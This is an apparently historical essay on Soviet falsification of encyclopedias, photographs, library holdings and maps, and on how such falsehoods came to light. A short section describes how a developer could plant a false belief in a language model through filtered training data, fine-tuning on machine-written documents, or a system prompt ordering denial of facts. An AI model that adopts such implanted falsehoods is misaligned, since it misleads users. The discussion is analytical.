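# State Rewriting of Encyclopedias and Archives, and Whether Language Models Can Hold Consistent Falsehoods

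## What keeping a falsehood consistent requires

State rewriting of records means changing an encyclopedia, map, census, photograph or archive to agree with what a government now wants people to believe. The Soviet Union did this for most of its existence, and several governments do it today. Researchers who work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have run into a similar problem. They want to know whether a developer can make a model treat a false claim as true, and whether its answers will stay consistent when people ask about it. Both cases involve an engineered falsehood, a false claim that an institution deliberately puts into a record or a model and tries to keep there.

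A retouched Soviet photograph is a small example of the work involved. In May 1961, a few weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, six leading cosmonauts posed for a group photograph at the Black Sea resort of Sochi. One of them, Grigory Nelyubov, later clashed with an army patrol, refused to apologize, and lost his place in the program. When the photograph appeared in print in Moscow in 1972, a retoucher had painted a crude, shadowy background over him.

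James Oberg, an American who spent years studying the Soviet space program, describes what happened next in *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (1988). In 1973 he noticed that Soviet books for foreign readers still carried the picture with all six men. He published the two versions together, and in 1982, apparently in response, Soviet publishers brought out two new ones. In one, an artist had filled the gap with the staircase that Nelyubov's body had hidden, and the other had a rosebush there. Meanwhile the cosmonaut Aleksei Leonov had told a Dutch journalist that the missing man dropped out after stomach spasms in a centrifuge. By the time the newspaper *Izvestiya* printed the real story in April 1986, removing Nelyubov from the photograph had required three different backgrounds and an invented illness.

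### How one false claim creates work

A dependent claim is a statement that must also change if a falsehood is to fit with everything around it. Nelyubov's removal involved many such claims, about causes, dates, arithmetic and citations. If he was never a cosmonaut, something else must explain why he trained with the men who flew. Any date for his departure has to agree with his transfer papers and with every picture in which he still appears. The Soviet Union picked twenty trainees in March 1960 and twelve of them eventually flew, so anyone who learns both numbers has eight men to account for. Oberg also found that memoirs and histories kept mentioning a "Grigoriy," not always kindly, without explaining who he was.

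Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, made this point more generally in a 2008 essay, *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Someone who falsely tells a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach can't tell in advance which dependent claims need fixing, because they don't know what geologists know. The pebble may be the wrong kind of rock, or not worn enough by water. In Yudkowsky's other example, a person invents a business trip, then a secret client to avoid describing the trip, and then, when the listener offers to phone the boss with thanks, a reason why the boss is out.

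Many facts, however, have few links that anybody can check. The pebble is an example. *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, reports a geologist's correction that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert could not tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, though a mountain pebble would stand out. Readers of the first essay added that people rarely check what they hear, and that a lie about one's own past motives may leave nothing to check. Yudkowsky had already conceded that not all lies come to light. His argument is best read as a claim that liars tend to underestimate how many links there are, not that every lie fails. Leonov's remark that another vanished trainee had left because of his "general physical condition" was a good lie because it was vague and medical, and an outsider had almost nothing to compare it with.

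The political theorist Hannah Arendt made a historian's version of the argument in *Truth and Politics* (1967). Facts occur in a context, so a lie that leaves the context unchanged doesn't fit it, and historians find the lie by looking for incongruities and signs of patching. Arendt worried about a state that rearranges the whole context, since no remaining facts would then contradict the lie. But she thought such projects tend to defeat themselves, because while an occasional liar may manage to stick to one falsehood, people who keep adjusting their story to new circumstances lose track of their own fabrications. The three Sochi backgrounds fit that description fairly well.

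A falsifier can also attack the rules people use to check claims, instead of falsifying each inconvenient fact. Yudkowsky gives the example of a creationist who finds it too laborious to lie about every organ of every animal, and so misstates the theory of evolution, and then the rules of scientific evidence. Similarly, a government that teaches its citizens that foreign publications are slander discredits many inconvenient documents at once.

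### Deleting, replacing and inventing

The number of dependent claims depends partly on what the falsifier does, and deleting a fact adds the fewest. If a publisher had never printed the Sochi photograph again, no artist would have had to decide what stood behind Nelyubov. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about private life, saying that silence carries less of this risk than an outright lie.

Deletion still has a drawback, because other people guess at what is missing. With no official account of the missing trainees, Western newspapers circulated lists of cosmonauts who had supposedly died on secret flights. Oberg notes that these guesses were mostly wrong and almost always worse than the truth.

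Replacing a fact requires new content that fits where the old fact was. The staircase was a competent replacement because the artist could work from other photographs from the same session, whereas the rosebush didn't match anything.

Invention, where the falsifier makes up something that never existed, can require a whole history, but the falsifier can limit that work by choosing a claim with few links to other facts. A chapter by the historian Asif Siddiqi in Andrews and Siddiqi's *Into the Cosmos* (2011) describes a case. To register Gagarin's flight as a world record, Soviet officials had to name the launch site, and the real one, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, was a secret missile range. Two junior officers picked a plausible town from a map, Baikonur, which was three hundred kilometers away. Official media kept up the story for more than two decades. The claim needed very little upkeep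 because it was only a name on a form. The name stuck, and the launch site is still called Baikonur.

### Five ways a falsehood comes to light

Sometimes the record contradicts itself. Anyone who compared the two 1982 pictures could see, without outside knowledge, that a staircase and a rosebush had not both been in the same spot.

A surviving copy can also expose a falsehood if it is unaltered and held where the falsifier cannot reach it. The books for foreign readers were such copies, and so were the pages on the police chief Lavrenty Beria that libraries abroad kept in their sets of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. A surviving copy undermines a falsehood more than a contradiction does, because it also supplies the missing information.

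A falsehood may conflict with physical evidence even if the documents support it. A rocket's path, for example, can be traced back to its launch site. Western observers widely knew the Soviet site's true location by the 1960s, but the Soviet press kept printing the false one. Siddiqi infers that the story was mainly for Soviet citizens, who were meant to think of their space program as purely civilian. A falsehood meant for one audience can therefore continue after another audience has discovered it.

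Changing a record can leave traces, such as different paper, a gap in numbering, or the smudge behind the five remaining cosmonauts. These traces need careful interpretation. CNN's report on a study of Soviet space photography describes a portrait of Gagarin that a retoucher altered to flatter him, whitening his smile and neatening the lettering on his helmet. Investigators can use a trace to decide where to look, but they usually can't tell from it what was there before.

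Finally, anyone who knows the accurate version may reveal it. Falsifiers often keep this version, the retained truth, because they need it. Crews had to travel to Tyuratam, for example, even though newspapers gave the launch site another name. In March 1961 a trainee named Valentin Bondarenko burned to death in a pressure chamber, and Soviet publications concealed it for twenty-five years. In 1984 an émigré surgeon, Vladimir Golyakhovsky, published a memoir about treating a horribly burned young lieutenant after a fire in an oxygen-filled chamber. He got the surname wrong but most of the other details right. *Izvestiya* confirmed the death two years later, in the same series of articles that explained what had happened to Nelyubov.

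People discover ordinary lies in much the same ways. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, asked 25 students to report, over ten weeks, each time they thought they had caught someone lying to them. The students reported 67 lies, more than half of which lasted longer than ten minutes. They had discovered 41 of the lies without any prior suspicion, and about 83% of the clues to those 41 were something other than the liar's manner. The most common was physical or documentary evidence, followed by a conflict with something the student already knew, information from a third person, and confession. The sample is small and consists of students, but the pattern agrees with several earlier studies. It suggests that a falsifier has more to fear from outside evidence and other people's knowledge than from looking suspicious.

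### A toy calculation

Suppose a falsehood requires *n* corrections and the censor misses each one with probability *p*. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, the censor's chance of making no errors is about 90% with 10 corrections, 50% with 69, and 37% with 100. With 1,000 corrections, it is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000. An error rate of 1% is a generous assumption, since people doing careful work such as writing or calculating commonly make errors in 1% to 5% of steps.

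This is the intuition behind the view that big lies must collapse, and it depends heavily on the independence assumption. Independence means that missing one correction makes the censor neither more nor less likely to miss another. In real censorship, the misses are related. Soviet censors used secret lists of forbidden subjects, so a subject missing from the list could get past all of them, while a subject on it would tend to alert all of them. From the late 1960s, as Andrews and Siddiqi recount, two men in a Moscow office reviewed everything published about the space program, down to postage stamps and museum placards, so their blind spots affected all of it.

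Shared errors of this kind make it much more likely that the censor misses nothing. Suppose the 1,000 corrections fall into ten batches of 100, and the censor has a 1% chance of overlooking each batch as a whole. The average number of missed corrections stays the same, but the chance of missing none rises from 0.004% to about 90%. When the censor does overlook a batch, though, a hundred uncorrected statements remain in one place. Oberg's discovery looks like a failure of this type, since an entire category of books, the ones for foreigners, still showed the faces that had been erased elsewhere.

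The calculation also leaves out the possibility that people don't bother to check. A missed correction exposes the falsehood only if someone notices it. If readers notice only one miss in a hundred, the chance that a given correction leads to exposure drops to 1 in 10,000, and a falsehood with 1,000 dependent claims has about a 90% chance of surviving, even when the errors are independent. A falsehood's survival depends at least as much on how many people are looking, and what they can compare, as on the falsifier's skill.

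### The falsehoods nobody found

All of the cases above are failures, because historians can study an alteration only after someone has discovered it. A perfect alteration looks exactly like an accurate record. Historians therefore cannot calculate how often states succeed, since the successes are missing from their count. Sánchez and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale, because their students could report only lies they thought they had detected. Five more people signed up but reported nothing, and no one knows how many lies they heard.

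Counting suspected cover-ups instead doesn't help, because some of them may have hidden nothing. By 1973 Oberg had compiled more than a dozen rumors of cosmonauts who died on secret missions, and he concluded that the stories of deaths in flight were all baseless.

The bias probably also skews the known cases toward clumsy work and toward countries whose archives later opened. It will make measured times to exposure too short, because the slowest cases have not been exposed yet. More pessimistically, Arendt thought that a lost mathematical theorem was far more likely to be rediscovered than an important fact that someone had lied away, because reasoning cannot recover an event. We can therefore use the historical cases to learn how falsehoods fail and what maintaining them required, but not to conclude that they usually fail.

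### Where a falsehood can sit in a language model

The selection problem is less severe with language models, because an experimenter can plant a falsehood and then count how often it survives.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. During training, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that the fragment that really came next gets a higher probability. The process repeats an enormous number of times. A typical chatbot has billions of weights, and no particular one contains the fact that Nelyubov was a cosmonaut, so a censor can't delete that fact the way they could cut a page out of an encyclopedia.

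A developer who wants the model to deny that fact can intervene in three places. The first is the training text. Before training, the developer can filter out documents that mention Nelyubov or add false ones about him. This is the closest of the three to deleting a record from an archive, where copies can also survive. The text is far too large for anyone to read, so a stray mention may remain.

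Another method is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers routinely do this to make a model polite or useful, but it can also put a false claim into the model's weights, for instance through many machine-written documents that take the claim for granted. The model has usually learned the accurate version by then, and researchers have to test whether fine-tuning overwrites that version or only suppresses it.

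The easiest place to put a falsehood is the system prompt, a set of instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message. The operator might write that Nelyubov never existed and that the model should say so. This takes a minute and doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains whatever it learned about Nelyubov. That puts it in something like Leonov's position with the Dutch journalist, with an official line that contradicts what it learned.

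Soviet editors could, at least in principle, list the pages that mentioned a man and change them one at a time. In all three places, the developer gives up this ability, because a chatbot composes a new answer to each question and its users choose the questions. Nobody can list all the dependent claims beforehand, so the developer has to hope that the model will infer them and change them to fit the falsehood.

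## The Soviet encyclopedias: replaced pages and withdrawn books

When the Soviet leadership turned on its police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in 1953, the editors of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* had to change four pages and a portrait. The encyclopedia was the state's main reference work, then partway through its second edition. Its fifth volume, which went to press in September 1950, contained an admiring biography of Beria. Stalin died on March 5, 1953, and his other heirs arrested Beria in June and had him shot in December. His fall was public by July 10, when the *Detroit News* ran the front-page headline "Beria Facing Death for Plot to Seize Rule," as shown in a newspaper dealer's listing, *Lavrentiy Beria purged as Soviet traitor*.

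### Four pages and a portrait

The second edition had a print run of 300,000, according to Vladimirsky (2019) in *Knowledge Is Power*, a history of the encyclopedia. The fifth volume was already on subscribers' shelves, so the publisher sent them a letter recommending that they remove pages 21 to 24 and the portrait between pages 22 and 23, and enclosed replacement pages. Time magazine, which reported the letter about a week after it arrived, quoted the advice to cut "with scissors or a razor blade." iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, which includes an English translation of the letter, adds that subscribers were to leave a margin of the old paper and paste the new pages onto it.

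Subscribers could remove only whole leaves, so the editors had to reprint everything else on pages 21 to 24, the two leaves that carried the Beria article. The new text also had to follow on from page 20, lead into page 25 and stay in alphabetical order, so the editors enlarged the neighboring entries on the Bering Sea, an eighteenth-century courtier named Bergholz and the philosopher Bishop Berkeley. Accounts differ on what filled most of the space. Time mentions pictures of the Bering Sea, while Vladimirsky describes a long entry on the strait. Either way, the new material was probably accurate, but it gave the false impression that the volume had never had an entry on Beria.

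Abraham Brumberg, who edited the US government journal *Problems of Communism*, later wrote mistakenly that the pages came from Volume II. Time's quotation of the letter, iBookBinding's translation and Vladimirsky all give Volume V. The letter's date is less certain. Brumberg puts it in early 1954, and iBookBinding puts it at the end of 1953, after Beria's execution. But an American newspaper reported on December 2, 1953, that the encyclopedia had dropped Beria's name, which suggests that some subscribers had the letter while he was still alive. Vladimirsky presents the replacement as a response to criticism that followed Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 speech against Stalin, which is at least two years too late.

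Later accounts also add details to the story. Hidabroot, a Jewish educational website, describes special teams that went from house to house tearing out the entry. Neither the letter nor Time's report mentions any teams, and a publisher that had them would not have needed to tell subscribers about using a razor blade. Vladimirsky writes that subscribers had to send the cut pages back, but the letter contains no such request. In TheArticle's *The importance of being Bering*, two engineers who worked in Budapest in the 1950s recall that a professor and a librarian there each received the package. This is evidence that the new pages reached subscribers outside the Soviet Union. But one of the two recollections gives twenty pages instead of four, with half a page still about Beria, accusing him of having spied for Britain. Beria's prosecutors made that accusation, so the writer may have confused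 the trial with the encyclopedia.

The publisher described the replacement of the Beria article in writing to every subscriber, so nobody had to detect it. The change also left traces that any reader could see, such as a strip of old paper in the binding and unusually long coverage of the Bering Sea. The publisher had no obvious way to learn which subscribers had cut out the article, and collectors now look for copies that still contain it. A government that edits an online archive avoids this problem because it doesn't need readers to make the change.

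### Two Roosevelts in one volume

A book is much easier to change before it leaves the bindery. Volume IX of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, a shorter companion work, came out in Moscow in 1941 with two different biographies of Franklin D. Roosevelt. He is a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie" in some copies and "an outstanding American statesman" in others, where the entry also mentions that Stalin had praised him.

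Brumberg explained the difference in a comment for the magazine *American Heritage*, which had printed the two entries together. According to a note inside the cover, the volume went to press on March 28, 1941, and the publisher planned 90,000 copies. On June 22, Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Britain became an ally and the United States a friend, so the first Roosevelt entry now insulted a country whose help the Soviet Union needed. Brumberg infers that the printers had not finished all the copies before the invasion. They scrapped the old pages in the remaining copies, and the binders inserted new pages.

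The new biography changed claims as well as tone, and Brumberg lists several points on which the two versions disagree. They differ on whether Roosevelt in the late 1930s was a warmonger or an opponent of "Hitlerite Germany," and on whether the New Deal, his program of economic relief and reform, was a "concession" to the masses or a policy directed against finance capital. They even differ on whether the US Supreme Court had wiped out the New Deal, which anyone with access to American newspapers could have checked.

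Brumberg inferred the timing, but the color of the paper supports the inference. The new pages are noticeably browner than the rest of the volume, as one would expect if the binders added them later from a different stock. To find out what had changed, a reader needed a copy from the earlier batch. Brumberg mentions no letter asking the owners of those copies to cut them up, so the state seems to have left both versions in circulation. Brumberg's comment also refers to the Beria letter, so it appeared at least twelve years after the binders added the pages, and someone may well have noticed the change sooner.

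### The editors who vanished between volumes

A more basic problem with the first edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was that it took twenty-one years to publish. The officials in charge planned twenty-five volumes in three years. The edition ran to sixty-five, published from 1926 to 1947, and the publisher released volumes as they were ready, not in alphabetical order. Volume 64 appeared in 1933, according to *Encyclopedia Through Its Own Lens* (Ribeiro de Matos, 2025), a comparison of the three editions. Volume 37 came out five years later. In the meantime, both the party line and the people running the encyclopedia had changed.

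Time compared the last volume's title page with earlier ones. Volume One had a board of fourteen editors, all of them Old Bolsheviks (party veterans), including Karl Radek and Nikolai Bukharin. As the volumes came out, Stalin's police imprisoned Radek and shot Bukharin, and the other names disappeared from the title page one by one. By Volume 37, in 1938, only the chief editor was left: Otto Schmidt, a mathematician and polar explorer who spent part of the worst period of repression in the Arctic. Schmidt put together a new board that included Andrei Vyshinsky, the state prosecutor. The last volume's title page still listed Schmidt, but no longer as chief editor. Vladimirsky found that ten of the first volume's twelve department editors were "repressed or died," but we can't tell from that phrase how many of the ten the state killed.

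The encyclopedia could also replace an author's name. The philosopher Jan Sten wrote the first edition's article on dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, but he was purged and the article appeared under the name of Mark Mitin, who survived the purges.

The publisher printed a list of editors in every volume, and together the lists were a dated record of the purge. It couldn't change the lists already in libraries, so a subscriber could see who had vanished by comparing two volumes. The second edition gave readers much less to compare. Its first volume named an academic board of twenty-two, but Vladimirsky found that the volumes no longer listed the departments and their editors, and did not give a year of publication. These omissions may have been meant to hide future purges, but they might equally have been a change in house style.

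In June 1937 Schmidt wrote to the Politburo, the party's top committee, that the encyclopedia needed a second edition as soon as possible because so many biographies and articles on Soviet policy required rewriting. He also proposed a special binding that would let the publisher easily remove and replace ideologically incorrect pages. Evidently nobody adopted it, since sixteen years later subscribers needed a razor blade to remove the article on Beria.

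### What later editions did with the purged

The second edition, published in the 1950s, dealt with the purged mainly by leaving them out. Ribeiro de Matos quotes the historian Jeff Loveland, who found that biographies' share of entries was half what it had been in the first edition, partly because the editors could no longer cover so many people. Deletion was the easiest solution, but the edition also stated falsehoods, including its account of the Katyn massacre.

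It also had an elaborate system for keeping its articles consistent. Vladimirsky describes how a subject editor approved each entry and sent it out for a second opinion. The entry then went back to the department editor, who could pass it to other departments that covered the same subject. An information department checked dates and events against officially approved reference works, and another check compared maps and pictures with the text. An editor signed off on each round. The work had about 96,000 entries and more than 15,000 contributors, and these checks were a serious attempt to catch the kind of contradiction that exposed the Sochi photograph. But they could only make an article agree with the party line at the time of printing, and Beria's biography presumably passed all of them.

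After Khrushchev's speech in February 1956, readers and academic journals demanded corrections, especially to the history of the revolution and the party. The publisher added a fifty-first volume in 1957 with revised entries and many new biographies. Loveland counts thousands of restored people. The state had reversed a large part of its deletions within about a decade, and anyone who owned the whole edition had both the original omissions and the corrections.

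The third and last edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, completed in 1978, included biographies of many victims of Stalin's purges. *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia* (The Christian Science Monitor, November 1982) reported that the newest official encyclopedia did not mention the mass purges, even though the party had denounced them in 1956. It therefore did not explain why so many of the victims' careers had ended in the same few years. The newspaper was probably describing a smaller reference work, since the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was already complete. Western historians thought at the time that the purges had involved up to a million executions, with millions more deaths in labor camps.

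Scholars usually describe the third edition as the least ideological of the three. Ribeiro de Matos doubts this, at least based on how each edition treated the subject of encyclopedias. The article on the French Encyclopedists has about 13,580 characters in the first edition, 3,530 in the second and 1,190 in the third. The last version drops the Marxist account of these writers as spokesmen for a rising middle class, and with it most of the historical explanation. Two entries are too few to characterize a thirty-volume work, but they show how a short article can seem neutral because it makes fewer claims that a reader might dispute and that an editor might later have to change.

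### Secret lists and closed stacks

Fallen officials appeared in newspapers, textbooks and library catalogs as well as encyclopedias. Glavlit, the censorship office that the Soviet government set up in 1922, was partly responsible for keeping all of these consistent. Its main tool was a secret list of forbidden subjects, usually revised every year. Siddiqi (2023) reports in *The materiality of secrets* that the first lists in the 1930s took up perhaps a few pages, while the 1987 list had 183 pages.

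The lists also covered military and economic secrets, so much of this growth had nothing to do with rewriting history. Officials at different levels read the same list differently and made contradictory decisions. People who had never seen a list often assumed that it covered more than it did. Siddiqi argues in earlier work that the authorities never made the system of secrecy stable and had to keep adding rules and procedures to maintain it.

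Glavlit's lists of forbidden information applied to new publications. For books already in print, officials needed lists of titles, and some of these lists survive. The All-Union Book Chamber's *Сводный список книг, подлежащих исключению из библиотек и книготорговой сети* (1960) is a consolidated list of books that libraries and bookshops had to remove. A Defense Ministry press printed it in numbered copies for a fixed set of recipients. Soyuzkniga's *Список книг, не подлежащих распространению в книготорговой сети* (1981) lists titles that the book trade could not distribute. Copy number 003032 of Soyuzkniga's list is marked "for official use."

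The removal of one politician could lead to a ban on dozens of works. The 1981 list includes more than forty by Mir Jafar Bagirov, the party leader of Azerbaijan and an ally of Beria, whom a Soviet court sentenced to death in 1956. They include wartime speeches and reports on the oil industry, most of them printed in runs of a few thousand copies. In one work from 1942, Bagirov promises to turn the Caucasus into a grave for Hitler's troops. After each title, the compilers noted that the ban covered all editions in all languages.

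Other entries are harder to explain. The compilers banned Georgian handbooks on growing tea, grapes and tung trees, and an Azerbaijani guide to growing eucalyptus, without giving reasons. Beria ran the Georgian party when the tea handbook came out in 1937, so it was probably banned because it praised him in a preface or carried his portrait. If so, a falsehood about one man had dependent claims even in a manual on tea, and censors had found them by the time the list was compiled, more than two decades after his death. The list also contradicts its own introduction, which says it covers books published after 1940, by including the 1937 tea handbook and many works from 1934.

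Removing a book required identifying it precisely, so the compilers recorded the author, title, publisher, year, number of pages and usually the print run. This made their lists a detailed bibliography of the books the state didn't want people to read, which may be why copies of the lists were numbered.

Some books removed from the open shelves survived. Large libraries kept banned material in closed stacks, known as *spetskhran*, which only approved readers could use. Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Spetsfondy* dates these collections to 1931, while Bolshakova (2025), in *Spetskhran as a Distinct Feature of the Soviet System*, places their beginnings just after the 1917 revolution and their final form at the end of the 1930s. After Stalin's death, Bolshakova writes, the authorities gave up mass purges of libraries and gradually let readers see more. When libraries dissolved the closed stacks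 in 1989 and 1990, some held as many as half a million books and periodicals, according to the historian of censorship Arlen Blium, cited in *The Features of Restricted Access to Information*.

The closed stacks preserved a large amount of true material, along with plenty that was false or merely foreign. Because the withdrawn books still existed, the falsification could be reversed, and a change of policy could expose it very quickly.

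Librarians could not reach private bookshelves, but fear led some owners to purge their own. Marriott Library's *Banned!* (2018), a piece about an album on Soviet Uzbekistan that later became illegal to own, quotes a memoir of the terror: "We started a purge of our books." The family's nanny carried out pail after pail. No official had sent the family a list, so they had to guess which authors had become dangerous. Like the writers who had never seen Glavlit's rules, they had good reason to guess broadly.

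### One photograph, with and without Malchenko

The state had to censor photographs as well as books, because a picture could show a purged person next to someone the state still honored. In February 1897, the members of a small revolutionary group in St. Petersburg posed for a photograph. They included Lenin and Alexander Malchenko, an engineering student whose mother let Lenin hide at her house. The tsar's police arrested the group soon afterward. Malchenko went into exile, returned in 1900, gave up revolutionary politics and became a senior engineer in Moscow.

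In 1929 the Soviet police arrested Malchenko on a false charge of sabotage, and the state executed him in November 1930. Retouchers then removed him from reproductions of the 1897 photograph. He reappeared in 1958, when the authorities cleared his name.

The first version and the last show the same people, so someone in an official archive, or at least with access to one, must have kept an unaltered copy while Malchenko was missing from the published versions. Nelyubov's retouchers had to keep inventing backgrounds, but Malchenko's publishers could easily produce the third version by going back to the original. Once the original returned to circulation, however, every book printed without him became evidence of the deletion.

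Malchenko was a minor figure, so removing him from a picture of Lenin required few other changes. More prominent people were harder to remove. Retouchers removed Leon Trotsky, Lev Kamenev and Artemic Khalatov, a former head of the state publishing house, from a photograph of the Soviet leaders taken on November 7, 1919. But Trotsky and Kamenev also appeared throughout the history of the revolution and the civil war.

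### Whether anyone had to believe it

The political scientist Lisa Wedeen's book on Syria, *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), suggests that the Soviet state may not have lost anything when people noticed these changes. The cult of President Hafez al-Assad made claims so extravagant that hardly anyone believed them, including many of the people who produced them, but Syrians had to act as if they did. Wedeen argues that this was enough for the regime, because each public performance showed others that people would obey, which made it harder to imagine acting together against the government.

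Haifeng Huang, also a political scientist, developed a related argument in *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015). Huang's idea is that a government can use propaganda to show how strong it is, even if the content persuades no one. The logic is easy to see in a simple signaling model. Suppose that flooding the country with propaganda costs a strong government *s* and a weak one *w*, and that discouraging protest is worth *b* to either of them. If

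*s* < *b* < *w*

then only the strong government finds the propaganda worth its cost. Citizens who see a lot of it can infer that the government is strong, and nothing in the argument depends on whether the propaganda is true or even plausible. Huang also surveyed students at a Chinese university. Those with more exposure to state propaganda were no more satisfied with the government than the others, but they rated its ability to keep order more highly and were less willing to join in dissent. A survey like this can't show that the propaganda caused the difference, though it is what the theory predicts.

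On this view, visible inconsistency does a state very little harm and may even help it. The Beria letter fits this view well. Beria's disgrace had been front-page news for months, so the new pages could hardly have deceived the adults who pasted them in. With the letter, the state was asking them to take part in the revision. Brumberg thought that intelligent Soviet citizens already understood official history as a reflection of the current party line. In Budapest, by the summer of 1956, people were joking that one never knows what the past will bring. Someone who reads an encyclopedia this way will not feel cheated when two editions differ, and will correctly conclude that the policy has changed.

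The letter was a fairly weak display of power, however, because the publisher only recommended the change and subscribers could ignore it without anyone finding out. Nobody knows how many complied, so we can't tell whether the display worked.

A bigger difficulty is that the state hid much of this activity, and a signal works only if people see it. Glavlit's lists were secret, the withdrawal lists went out in numbered copies, and the binders of the Roosevelt volume apparently inserted the new pages without telling the reader. If officials had wanted only obedience, they could have left Bagirov's speeches on the open shelves and watched people avoid them. Instead they spent decades keeping readers from finding them, which suggests that they cared what people knew.

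Wedeen and Huang could draw on Siddiqi's research to answer this. He describes a "parasitic bureaucracy" of offices and paperwork that existed only because of the secrecy system. Officials in such a system may keep material secret out of habit, or to protect themselves, without any theory of what the public should believe. I doubt that habit alone explains the silent replacement of Roosevelt's biography within weeks or months of an invasion, but it could well explain the tea handbook.

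The people who pasted in the Bering Sea pages remembered Beria, but a student who opened the same volume twenty years later might not. Vladimirsky notes that many people used even the first edition in place of university textbooks. The deletion could work on young readers without their believing anything false about Beria or Malchenko, as long as they had no reason to ask about them. The theories of Wedeen and Huang mostly concern adults who can compare the official claim with what they already know, and apply less to people whose knowledge comes from the altered record.

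There is also some evidence that heavy-handed propaganda harms the government that uses it. In experiments Huang published in 2018, such propaganda made Chinese respondents less willing to protest but gave them a worse opinion of the regime. A government might accept that trade for a long time, but it would have a problem if it later needed people to trust what it published.

### The editors in 1991

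In November 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union, the staff of the Soviet Encyclopedia publishing house told a reporter that they wanted to print the truth but could no longer find it (*When Facts Become Fiction*, Los Angeles Times). "We don't know where it lies anymore," said Andrei Zaitsev, the head of the history department, who added that historians didn't know either. As recently as 1989, party officials were pressing the editors to call Lenin the great leader and teacher of the world's workers. By 1991 there was no party line to follow, and Zaitsev sometimes could not find a historian who could write an entry.

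Some of the editors' questions had nothing to do with falsification. They didn't know what their country would be called by the time a book came out, and they pointed out that Mikhail Gorbachev didn't know either. How to define socialism was also an open question in 1991, and no archive could have settled it. But other questions were about events that the state had documented at the time and then concealed. The editors asked for the true figures on the collectivization of agriculture and wondered which of Stalin's associates deserved the label "organizer of mass repressions."

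At the time of the admission, the Soviet state still had accurate records of its past. Libraries had just opened closed stacks containing hundreds of thousands of items, and state archives held many more. But the people who wrote the encyclopedia were not the people who had kept those records. Their reference works had been checked for decades against other approved reference works. When that approval lost its meaning, the editors had no independent way to tell which of their 96,000 entries were sound.

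## Soviet maps: a false set for the public, a true set for the state

The Soviet army needed accurate maps, so the state made a true set for its own use and a false set for the public. Its mapmakers therefore had to know the real geography, unlike the encyclopedia editors of 1991, who could publish without knowing what was true.

In 1988 Viktor Yashchenko, the chief Soviet cartographer, admitted to *Izvestiya* that the state had falsified its public maps. "Roads and rivers were moved," he said. "City districts were tilted." According to TIME's *Which Way to Lenin's Tomb?*, his admission covered virtually all maps of the country over the previous fifty years. The secret police had given the orders, and Yashchenko blamed the "spy mania" of the 1930s. The map dealer Geographicus dates police control of the state mapping office to 1935, when the government put it under the NKVD, the ministry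 that ran the secret police. Brunner (2009), in *Im Dienst der Sowjetmacht*, a study of Soviet and East German map falsification, writes that Stalin ordered strict secrecy soon afterward. From then on the state usually kept topographic maps secret if their scale was 1:1,000,000 or more detailed, including its sheets of an international world map that most countries let anyone buy.

### How cartographers spoiled the public maps

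The simplest method was to leave out detail. *Maps for Ordinary Consumers versus Maps for the Military* (Postnikov 2002) found that every map for ordinary users, whatever its printed scale, derived from a single map of the country at 1:2,500,000. One millimeter on that map represents 2.5 kilometers, so a city ten kilometers across is four millimeters wide. Enlarging it a hundred times produces a city plan 40 centimeters wide with almost no streets. Using a single base map also kept many dependent claims consistent, since any change to it would carry over to the maps that publishers made from it.

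In the 1970s the cartographers also falsified the base map, using a projection (a rule for transferring positions from the globe to paper) that introduced random distortions. Postnikov, who had worked as a surveyor in the civilian mapping service, told the journalist Greg Miller that the aim was to make it "impossible to recreate the real geography of a place from the map." Miller (2015) adds that Stalin awarded the projection's inventor a State Prize, but Stalin died in 1953, so either the prize or the date must be wrong.

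There was a good reason to make the distortion random. If a censor shifts every place five kilometers east, anyone who knows the true position of one town can calculate the shift and undo it everywhere. Stretching, rotating and shearing the whole map is only slightly safer. A distortion of that kind sends each point (*x*, *y*) to

(*ax* + *by* + *c*, *dx* + *ey* + *f*)

If the same affine distortion is applied to the whole map, it has six unknown numbers, and a user can find them all from three places whose true positions are known, provided the three don't lie on one line. If the distortion varies from area to area, the user needs known places in every area, and someone who already has that many has little need for the map.

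The Soviet Union extended the policy to its allies in September 1965, at a conference of mapping services in Moscow. The new rules reserved topographic maps for the armed forces and required any public map more detailed than 1:1,000,000 to have a distorted grid and inaccurate positions. East Germany adopted them less than three weeks later. Its military offices drew "camouflage templates" that marked what to delete from each sheet and how far to skew the border, so the templates, like the lists of banned books, recorded precisely what the state wanted to hide.

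Papp-Váry's *Distorted Hiking Maps in Hungary between 1975–1990* describes the Hungarian method, which followed a 1973 ministerial order. Cartographers laid pieces of accurate maps on a slanting plate and photographed them, which shrank some parts and stretched others. The rules allowed hiking maps only at 1:40,000, 1:60,000 or 1:80,000, so that nobody could lay one over an older military map. Neighboring sheets had to have different scales, which must also have made it harder to see that their edges didn't match.

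East Berlin's city plans were less careful. They showed West Berlin as empty land that nevertheless had a good urban railway.

### Salmi moves east

Salmi, a town on the eastern shore of Lake Ladoga near Finland, lies at 31°53′ east, just west of the 32° meridian. Brunner traced its position through thirty years of Soviet atlases. The great world atlas of 1939, when Salmi still belonged to Finland, correctly places it west of the meridian, as do the *Atlas Mira* (World Atlas) of 1954 and the *Atlas SSSR* of 1962. The *Atlas Mira* of 1967 shows it east of the meridian, as do a 1967 sheet of a world map that seven socialist countries produced together and the *Atlas SSSR* of 1969.

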